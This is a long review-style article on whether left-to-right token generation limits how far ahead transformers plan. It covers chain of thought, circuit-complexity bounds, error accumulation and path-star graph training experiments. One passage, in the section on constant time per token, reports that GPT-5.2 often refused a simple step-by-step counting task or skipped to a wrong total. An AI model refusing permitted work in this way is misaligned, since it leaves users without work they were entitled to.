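# Does next-token generation limit how far ahead transformers can plan, and do written plans make up for it?

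## How transformers generate text and what planning ahead means

Transformer language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text from left to right in small pieces and never revise a piece once they have written it. Researchers disagree about whether this limits a model's ability to make a good early choice when the right choice depends on something much later in the text. A related, more practical question is whether models do better when they write out a plan before starting on a problem.

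In one of many informal tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues (2023) asked it how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250. GPT-4 gave a wrong number when it had to state the number first, but it correctly answered 18 when told to list the primes and then count them. Bubeck and colleagues took failures like this as a sign that models built on next-word prediction lack foresight. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites their work as one source of a growing suspicion that such a model is merely an "impressive improv artist".

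The prime question is weak evidence because it is one question put to one model, GPT-4, in 2023, and the result has several possible explanations. Maybe no system that writes left to right could have done better, or maybe the same system could have with different training. The failure may also have had little to do with foresight, if GPT-4 could do too little computation before it had to give the number. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how transformers generate text.

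### Tokens, attention and the forward pass

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with "your" and "that" less likely. To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. If it appends "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but a twelve-word German title in the same textbook splits into 27.

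This loop is autoregressive generation: the model produces one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. In symbols, the probability of a three-token answer is

P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂),

with the question itself standing behind every bar. The program must settle r₁ before it draws r₂, and nothing in the loop allows it to return to r₁ afterwards.

The transformer is the network that computes each of these probabilities. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first combines information from different positions. For each position, it compares a "query" vector with the "key" vector at every available position, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores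 into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the "value" vectors at those positions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In the part of the transformer that writes the output, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero and each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. GPT, Claude and Llama all use this left-to-right design, which Jurafsky and Martin call a decoder.

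One run through the stack of layers, called a forward pass, produces one next-token prediction. A given model applies the same number of layers whether the next token is an obvious "the" or the count of primes between 150 and 250. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers in each half of their translation model, and current models have many more. A longer context gives attention more material to work on at once, but it doesn't add sequential steps to the forward pass.

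A transformer carries information from one token to the next through hidden activations and through the written tokens themselves. Activations are the intermediate vectors the model computes at each position, and attention lets later positions read them. A forward pass can therefore compute results that only become useful several tokens later. But each layer can read only what the layer below it produced, at the same position or an earlier one, so a chain of dependent steps through activations alone can't be longer than the number of layers, however many positions take part. A written token goes back into the first layer as new input, so all the layers can work on it again. When GPT-4 listed the primes before giving the total, later passes could build on each prime it had written, but when it had to give the total at once, the number of dependent steps was limited by the number of layers.

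### Writing out the steps

A model can work through a problem in writing by producing a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. In one of the paper's problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the worked examples in its prompt contained only answers. When the examples spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

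The researchers also tested why this works, using two variations that bear on the prime question. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. This gave it extra forward passes without any written reasoning, and it did about as well as when it answered directly. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and accuracy again stayed near the baseline. The steps therefore helped only when they had content and came before the answer. The result with the dots is roughly what one would expect from how transformers work, since a dot carries no partial result back to the first layer. However, these were 2022 models, and chain of thought helped only those with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

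### Training on the next token, and on outcomes

The generation process described above is separate from training, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as the same.

In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to give a high probability to each token that actually came next in existing text. It predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a parlour game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word. The other player reveals the right word after each guess, so the next guess never builds on a wrong one. After training, the model generates each token from the text it has already written, including any mistakes.

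Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish teacher forcing from autoregressive generation because each can fail differently. A model may learn to predict the next token well but still fail on a long answer because small errors accumulate. An outer procedure that checks the text and backtracks might then correct the answer. But if teacher forcing failed to teach the model the right early token, checking cannot recover a plan that the model never learned.

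Next-token training puts some pressure on a model to store information for later use. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out that later positions read the activations of earlier ones, so an error at a later position also sends a correction back to the earlier computation. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token prediction as a one-step training signal that biases a model towards a narrow horizon. However, teacher forcing never has the model choose an early token, continue the text from it, and adjust that choice based on the result.

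Reinforcement learning does this, and developers now apply it after the first stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a Chinese laboratory's report on its reasoning model, describes how it was used to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete answers, and a rule-based check scored each one for a correct final result and the required format. The training procedure then made the tokens of answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and those of answers that scored below it less likely. No one showed the model how to reason, but over training its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, often after writing "wait". Its accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

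A model that has learned in this way to write a long chain of thought before answering is a reasoning model. It still generates one token at a time, but training has reinforced or discouraged the first token of its answer based on an ending that may come thousands of tokens later. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) draws a comparison with chess, where a program trained to guess a grandmaster's move differs from one that picks the move most likely to win, even though both output one move at a time. The comparison is fair for training, but it doesn't establish what generating one token at a time allows a model to do.

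### What counts as planning ahead

Planning ahead here means choosing an early step because of its later consequences. Noci and colleagues give a small example with a 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A model fills in the blanks in order. The first blank's row and column allow either 1 or 3, but the next blank can only take 3, so the first must be 1. A model that considers only the first blank's row and column will choose wrongly about half the time, and when it reaches the second blank, it is too late to change the first. This is a lookahead task, meaning that a later part of the answer must be worked out before an earlier part can be chosen correctly.

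A task can be difficult without requiring lookahead. The apples problem takes two steps, but neither depends on what follows it. The prime question is a borderline case. It requires lookahead only because the total has to come before the list. If the list came first, the task would be simple counting.

A model might plan latently, working out later steps in its hidden activations without writing them down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate this with the sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". For them, latent planning requires an internal representation of the coming word that causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits it (backward planning). Many cases involve only forward planning.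 In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so the representation does not cause that choice. The test is deliberately strict, because a researcher could predict many future tokens from the activations of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that would not be planning.

With a chain of thought, a model can look ahead in writing before it commits to an answer. In the Sudoku, it may try 3 in the first blank, find that no number is left for the second, and go back to 1. The failed attempt stays in the text, but it does no harm because it isn't part of the answer. A chain of thought need not involve planning, however, as the apples example shows.

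A written plan is a short outline of the steps that the model writes before carrying out any of them. *Plan Then Action* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits the output into a plan t, which gives the overall direction without any concrete calculation, and a chain of thought c, which follows and is conditioned on both the question and t. In the apple example, t might read "subtract what the kitchen used, then add what it bought", and the numbers would appear only in c. Plan-first prompting means asking an existing model for such an outline, as the 2023 prompt Plan-and-Solve does.

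The model also writes its plan one token at a time. Writing the first line of an outline may require some sense of where the solution is going, and a poor first line stays in the context while the model generates the rest. A written plan therefore cannot remove the need for foresight. At best, it moves the early commitments into a shorter text, where they may be easier to get right.

Identifying what a plan contributed also requires care. In the prime example, Bubeck and colleagues gave the outline (list, then count) in their instruction, and GPT-4 supplied the written steps. The improvement could be due to either. Reasoning models make this harder to separate because they may sketch an approach without being asked. The effect of a plan is best measured by comparing chains of thought with and without a plan in front of them. Comparing a planned solution with an answer given without written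 steps mostly measures the benefit of writing things down.

### Three questions

Researchers still claim that next-token models lack foresight, usually in combination with other criticisms. Noci and colleagues object that the model must commit to a token at every step, that it spends one forward pass on each token however hard it is to predict, and that its training signal reaches only one step ahead. Dou and colleagues write that decoding is autoregressive and "locally greedy" and so offers little global planning, and they propose explicit plans as a remedy. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, sorts the proposed remedies into families, including "plan-then-generate" methods. These criticisms and remedies rest on separate claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

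Whether generating text from left to right limits planning is a question about what a transformer could do under the best possible training. The answer may well be different for a model limited to a single forward pass than for one that can write as much as it likes before answering.

Training on next tokens could limit planning, because teacher forcing may never lead a network to a solution it is able to represent. Testing this requires training models on tasks with a known solution and seeing what they learn. Path-star graphs are small artificial puzzles designed for this purpose.

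Even if both of the limits above are real, a written outline might compensate for them, or it might have the same limits in a shorter form. A model that already writes long chains of thought may gain little more from an outline.

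## Theory: what left-to-right generation can and cannot do

### The chain rule

The simplest defence of autoregressive generation is the chain rule of probability, by which the product formula given earlier for a three-token answer holds for answers of any length and for any distribution over them. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, this means that for every source of text there is some next-token predictor that, sampled one token at a time, produces each possible text exactly as often as the source does. The source could be a chess champion or a program that writes only optimal delivery routes. In the 4×4 Sudoku, the right predictor gives 1 a probability of 100% in the first blank. Left-to-right generation can therefore, in principle, produce any text, however much foresight went into it.

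The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but the model still has to compute them. The probability of the first token is a sum over every way the text could continue:

P(r₁) = Σ P(r₁, r₂, r₃), over all possible r₂ and r₃.

In a lookahead task, most of the computation is in that sum, and how much is needed can depend heavily on the order in which the text is written. Suppose every text in a collection consists of two large prime numbers and their product. The model only has to multiply if the primes come first, but if the product comes first, it has to factor the product before it can write either prime, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The chain rule holds in both orders, but it doesn't tell us whether a transformer can do the computation in one forward pass or whether training would teach it to.

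### Error accumulation

Real predictors also make mistakes. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that these mistakes doom autoregressive models on long outputs. Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability e at every step, its mistakes are independent of one another, and only one answer counts as correct. The probability that all n tokens are right is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

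With e = 0.01 and n = 200, this comes to about 13%. At 1,000 tokens it is roughly 1 in 23,000.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, backed this worry with experiments and two theorems. They tested models on multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, after further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, was nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step. When they traced the models' written steps, they usually found more errors inherited from an earlier wrong value than new ones.

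One of the theorems covers procedures that apply the same step again and again to their own output. Let sₙ be the probability that the result is still correct after n steps, e the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the chance that a step turns a wrong intermediate result back into a right one. Then

sₙ = (1 − e) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁),

and in the long run sₙ settles at c / (c + e). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than e, because in their tasks a wrong value leads back to the right one only by luck. Success then falls towards zero. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption, as one can see by working the formula for e = 0.01 with different values of c:

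| Chance of recovery at each step (c) | Correct after 200 steps | Correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 19% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 90% |

A model that repairs a mistake with a 9% chance at each later step would stay at 90% however long it wrote.

A model that rereads its own work, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do, can find and repair its mistakes rather than rely on luck. If it could never repair a mistake, it would have to make fewer than one per 20,000 tokens to reach its 77.9% accuracy on competition problems with 5,000-token answers. The experiments in *Faith and Fate* predate reasoning models of this kind. Dziri and colleagues note that the theorems apply to anything that carries out reasoning steps with some chance of error, so they aren't specific to left-to-right writing.

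Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the simple formula treats all tokens alike. They divide the n tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

By one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens, which would be 18 in a 200-token answer. If a model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time and never errs elsewhere, it succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 13% if every token had a 1% error rate.

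However, that gain comes from assuming fewer mistakes, not from concentrating them on a few tokens. If the model still makes an average of two mistakes per 200 tokens, all on the 18 key tokens, it gets each key token wrong 11% of the time and its success rate drops back to 12%. And if key tokens remain 9% of the text, the success rate still decays exponentially, only more slowly. A 2,000-token text would have 180 key tokens, and even with the lower error rate the model would succeed 16% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. Their argument would then hold, but they acknowledge that no one has yet measured the quantities in their formula together on a single benchmark.

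They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and a program takes the most common answer. Majority voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, which they consider incompatible with uniformly compounding errors. That conclusion seems too strong, because the right answer could be the most common one even if each attempt had only a 13% chance of being right, as long as the wrong answers differed from each other.

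There is some direct evidence that errors do build up. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports excess errors that grow with length in text from GPT-2-era language models, and suggests that these errors contributed to the models' tendency to repeat themselves. So the rebuttals show that exponential decay isn't inevitable, but they don't rule out some accumulation of errors.

Whether a model can recover from a mistake also depends on when the mistake becomes visible. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that success decays exponentially if later tokens can never undo an error, and that a checker slows the decay if it restores a correct text whenever it finds a deviation. In code, a checker can catch an unmatched bracket or a wrong data type soon after the model writes it. In a poem, whether a word is right may depend on lines that don't exist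 yet, so a checker that reads only the text so far can't verify it. Majumdar supports the contrast between code and prose with correlations over only 32 tokens of benchmark answers, so the contrast is best treated as a plausible illustration.

Lookahead tasks have the same problem as the poem. In the Sudoku, a wrong number in the first blank breaks no rule until the model reaches the second. This failure has little to do with accumulating errors, since it can happen however short the answer is. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the formula assumes that the model has learned to predict each token accurately, which may not be true in a lookahead task.

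### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study the limits of a single forward pass by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The basic proof replaces each layer with a small circuit that gives the same output. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit (the longest path from an input to the output) doesn't grow with input length. Because attention averages over many positions, the circuit needs majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, as well as AND, OR and NOT gates.

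TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that it stores its internal numbers with a realistic number of digits. Some tasks that sound easy are probably outside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list three: simulating a finite-state machine, deciding whether one node in a directed graph can be reached from another, and solving systems of linear equations.

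Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. The bounds also describe what happens as inputs grow while the number of layers stays the same, so they don't give the input size at which a particular model will fail.

Chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute because every written token goes back through all the layers. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies two school tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving linear equations. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. (This assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most theorists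 believe.) But a transformer of constant size can do both tasks if it writes out the working, with five layers for the expressions and four for the equations. Answering directly is hard because some steps depend on others, not because of the total amount of arithmetic.

Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and two others. The models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than any in their training.

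*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that a transformer with T intermediate tokens can carry out about T successive steps, instead of only as many as its layers allow. This is enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal distinguish three cases:

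- If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains very little. It still can't decide whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another, under standard assumptions, and they found no concrete problem on which so short a chain would help.
- If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine.
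- If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote. The model never has to revise a token, because a later entry for the same position replaces the earlier one. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual design, so it shows what is possible in principle rather than how GPT or Claude works.

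These results also imply that an outline of a few lines adds very little computation of its own on a large problem, because it barely lengthens the text. If such a written plan helps, it must do so mainly by guiding the longer chain of thought that follows.

### A worked example: following a chain of links

In one task, a model gets a shuffled list of links, in which A leads to F, F leads to C, C leads to K and so on, and must find the item k links after A. This is easy with a chain of thought, because the model can write F, then C, then K, looking up one link per token and finishing after k tokens.

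A single forward pass can follow a long chain of links in fewer layers than there are links, because each additional layer can double the distance covered. The first layer stores, at each item's position, the item its link leads to. In the second layer, each position copies the destination stored at that linked item, which is two links away from its own. All positions update at the same time, so the third layer reaches four links ahead, the fourth eight, and the fifth sixteen.

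*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a version of this task needs no more than ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down). In this version, each link leads from a letter to whatever followed that letter's previous occurrence. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen links. If a widely used conjecture about parallel computing is correct, a transformer of moderate width can't do much better than this.

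Small transformers trained on sequences of 100 letters closely matched the formula. A four-layer model could follow up to 4 links, a five-layer model up to 8 and a six-layer model up to 16. By contrast, a one-layer model with a chain of thought needs at least k written tokens to follow k links, unless it is extremely wide.

A model can use the doubling method to look ahead. To choose the right road at a fork, it can follow the links back from the destination before it writes anything. By the same formula, 32 layers would be enough for a chain of more than a billion links, far longer than any prompt could hold. The proof allows each position to perform any calculation on its own contents, so a real model would probably need more layers. Even so, a lack of layers is unlikely to explain why a large model fails to look five or ten links ahead.

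Other tasks may have no such shortcut. Two examples are iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder after division, and working out the output of a logic circuit gate by gate. Researchers believe that both are inherently serial. In experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers to learn such tasks, or couldn't learn them at all, while those with a chain of thought needed only a few.

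### Constant time per token

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, draws a stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of computation per token. He argues that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning, because real reasoning takes longer on harder problems. A model that answers "yes" or "no" in one token does about as much computation on an intractable scheduling problem as on a trivial one of the same length.

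Only the number of layers is constant, since attention takes longer as the context grows. This makes little difference to Kambhampati's argument when the model answers immediately, and the circuit results support him: a transformer can't reliably solve arbitrarily large serial problems in one forward pass.

The argument doesn't apply to a model that can write as much as it needs. Every ordinary computer also does a limited amount of work in each step, and it solves harder problems by taking more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works the same way, with one token for each step of the machine. The total time matters, and it can grow with the problem if the number of tokens does.

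For some tasks, a chain of thought has to grow with the input. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model of a transformer, in which only a limited amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part each time the model produces a token. Under that assumption, three tasks need a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that add up to zero in modular arithmetic, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. By contrast, following k links needs no more than k tokens, even if the list of links is much longer.

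They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, on inputs of up to about 100 items. With its internal reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. They then switched internal reasoning off again and asked for visible reasoning of a fixed length. On the number-matching and graph tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy at the largest size. So a model limited to a fixed number of words does face something like the limit Kambhampati describes.

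Even a long chain of thought isn't enough for the hardest problems. If the fastest possible algorithm for a problem takes t(n) steps on an input of length n, a chain of thought that solves it needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. A forward pass takes at most about n² steps, so with a shorter chain, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. So unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no chain of polynomial length can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard. This limit applies to every algorithm, including classical planners, which search for a valid sequence of actions from a formal description of the problem.

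Kambhampati could still fairly reply that having enough time to reason is different from reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues found an example when they told GPT-5.2 to count the ones in a string step by step in its visible answer. Although a sequence of easy steps would have solved the task, the model often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

### What is possible and what a model learns

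The positive results in this theory concern what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. Researchers usually prove them by constructing suitable weights, which doesn't show that training would find such weights. Sanford and colleagues saw their small models learn something close to the doubling method, but they leave open why training found it. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

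Trained models often fall well short of these bounds. A majority gate decides whether a string has more ones than zeros, so this task is in TC⁰. An attention head can do most of it in one layer by averaging all positions equally. Yet GPT-5.2's answers were soon no better than guesses when it had to answer directly. Similarly, Dziri and colleagues say that all the tasks in *Faith and Fate* belong to a class that transformers can express, but their GPT-3 still failed on larger problems after further training.

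Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, found such a gap on a lookahead task. They gave small autoregressive transformers a shuffled list of links with one misleading branch, and varied how far ahead the model had to look to choose correctly. After 50,000 training examples, the models did little better than chance when they had to look ahead more than one step, and the data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. Enlarging the model from 6 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with the same data, didn't solve the problem. But LLaMA 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, mastered every distance tested after further training on the task.

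All of these models wrote from left to right, so that format can't explain why the smaller ones failed. Ye and colleagues don't separate the effect of LLaMA's size from that of its earlier training. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute such failures to teacher forcing. This is a claim about how models learn, so testing it requires training experiments.

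## Training experiments on graph path-finding

To test whether next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, researchers need a task in which they know exactly how much lookahead each token requires. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star graph for this purpose. Several branches of equal length lead out from a start node (a numbered point). The model gets the whole graph as a shuffled list of links, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one branch, and has to write the path from start to goal.

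### One graph worked by hand

Suppose the start is 7, the branches are 7–3–5–1 and 7–9–4–8, and the goal is 8. The model might see the links in this order:

4→8, 7→3, 5→1, 9→4, 7→9, 3→5.

The correct answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. The model can copy the 7 from the question, but then it has to choose between 3 and 9. Both are linked to 7, and neither link includes 8. The numbers are random and the branches are equally long, so nothing about 3 or 9 alone shows which is right. The model has to work out the rest of the branch before it can write the first step from 7.

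It could follow both branches outwards and see which one ends at 8. Starting from the goal is easier, because only one link leads into 8, from 4, and only one leads into 4, from 9, which is next to the start. Tracing back never involves a choice, however many branches there are.

Once the model has written 9, the rest is easy, because only one link leaves 9, which goes to 4, and only one leaves 4, which goes to 8. A model that wrote 3 by mistake could continue just as easily to 5 and 1, but it would finish at the wrong node. With d branches, a model that picks a neighbour of the start at random and then follows the links will be right 1/d of the time.

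### The shortcut in teacher forcing

Under teacher forcing, the correct 9 is already in the model's input when it has to predict 4, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 9. The same lookup works for 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. More training data wouldn't help, because the shortcut works on every path-star graph.

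The shortcut gives correct predictions, but it removes most of the training signal. The tokens 9, 4, 8 are the backward search written in reverse, so a model that had to predict all of them from the graph alone could learn that search one link at a time. With the shortcut, the model soon predicts 4 and 8 almost perfectly and learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the whole backward search just from predicting the first step, 9.

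Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this may take exponentially long. If a model has C simple operations to choose from, such as finding a node in the list and reading the node before it, and must perform l of them in a row, there are Cˡ possible sequences. With ten operations, that is 10,000 sequences for four steps and 10¹⁹ for nineteen. If even one operation is wrong, the result is an arbitrary node, so the model gets no sign that the others were right. It can't improve gradually and has to find the whole sequence at once.

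This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions to it. One is path-star graphs, where every backward step is the same operation. A model that tends to repeat one operation would only have to try ten possibilities, however long the path was. Bachmann and Nagarajan also expect short paths to be learnable, because there are fewer sequences to search.

### Accuracy no better than guessing

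Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (GPT-Mini) from scratch and further trained GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained model from OpenAI. They also trained a Mamba model, which processes text recurrently instead of using attention. For each graph shape, they generated 200,000 training graphs and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes couldn't explain a failure. They trained until the models fitted the training graphs perfectly, and ran the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case they learned the solution late.

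The table gives the percentage of test graphs on which each model wrote the whole path correctly. The last two columns show results for GPT-2 Large trained in two altered ways.

| Branches | Links from start to goal | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, path reversed | GPT-2 Large, "teacherless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
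| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the accuracy of all the models stayed at about 1/d or below. On graphs with 20 branches, they had difficulty fitting even the training data. Mamba's failure suggests that attention isn't the cause, since Mamba doesn't use it.

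Further tests support the shortcut explanation. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time on every graph shape except the widest, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini almost always finished the path, even when it was about 40 nodes long. The failure therefore happened entirely at the first choice and had little to do with accumulating errors.

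In the reversed control, the model had to write 8, 4, 9, 7 instead of 7, 9, 4, 8. Each token then needed only one lookup, and GPT-2 Large solved nearly every graph. The two smaller models did as well except on graphs with 20 branches. So these networks can learn every step of the backward search through ordinary next-token training, as long as the answer is ordered so that each token requires only one step.

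In the "teacherless" control, the path stayed in its normal order, but identical dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier tokens in the model's input. The model couldn't use the shortcut and had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large solved most of the graph shapes, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. The models trained from scratch nearly always failed, because without the shortcut they couldn't fit even the training data. Teacherless training is a form of multi-token prediction, so this result was also an early argument for changing the training objective.

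Another experiment in the paper trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first step. It scored 50% with two branches and 19% with five, about what guessing would give. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut. When the model trains on the whole path, the shortcut keeps the later tokens from helping it learn that step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends well beyond graphs. A novelist has to decide what explains a plot twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, but a model trained on the finished novel is given those scenes first and can infer the explanation from them. They conjecture that such a model would generate arbitrary twists and then make up explanations for them. They didn't test this, and they say it's unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

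### Small changes that make the task learnable

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the broader conclusion by showing that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn the task after small changes to the training data. The models had eight layers and trained on 100 million new graphs, so they could not memorise a fixed set. Without further changes to the data, they still failed in every run, even on graphs with nine nodes.

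One of the changes that worked was masking, in which Frydenlund hid some of the correct earlier tokens during training. If the 9 is hidden when the model has to predict 4, the model can't look up the link that begins with 9, but it can still find 4 by tracing back one link from 8. Choosing 9 at the start requires the same step and then one more, so the model can learn the shorter search first and extend it.

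Letting the question name any node on the branch as the goal, not only the last one, has a similar effect. If the goal is 9, the model can copy it. If the goal is 4, the model has to go back one link, and if it is 8, two. Training on branches of mixed lengths also gives the model easier versions of the same search. Frydenlund trained models mostly on trees, whose branches split again further out, and tested them on path-star graphs. Each split gives the model another, smaller choice between branches to learn from.

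Frydenlund found that changing the order of the links also helped, for a different reason. The links of each branch were listed from the start outwards, though still mixed in with links from other branches. Each position in a left-to-right transformer can use only itself and earlier positions, so a model given fully shuffled links has to learn one way of joining two links when the one nearer the start comes earlier in the list and another when it comes later. Part of the original difficulty therefore came from how the graph was written down.

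Frydenlund repeated most experiments five times with different random starting points and counted a run as successful if the model wrote more than 95% of paths correctly. These are the numbers of successful runs on graphs with two branches, with a dash where there is no reported result:

| Change to the training data | 4 links | 6 links | 8 links | 11 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
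| Links of each branch in order | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Some earlier tokens hidden | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal anywhere on the branch | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Mixed lengths, up to the one shown | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Trees | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Every method became unreliable as the graphs grew. Adding branches usually lowered the success rate too. With five branches and six links, none of these changes worked in more than three of five runs. Some of the zero success counts might have risen with more training, since four of the five runs with ordered links were above chance on the 11-link graphs when training ended.

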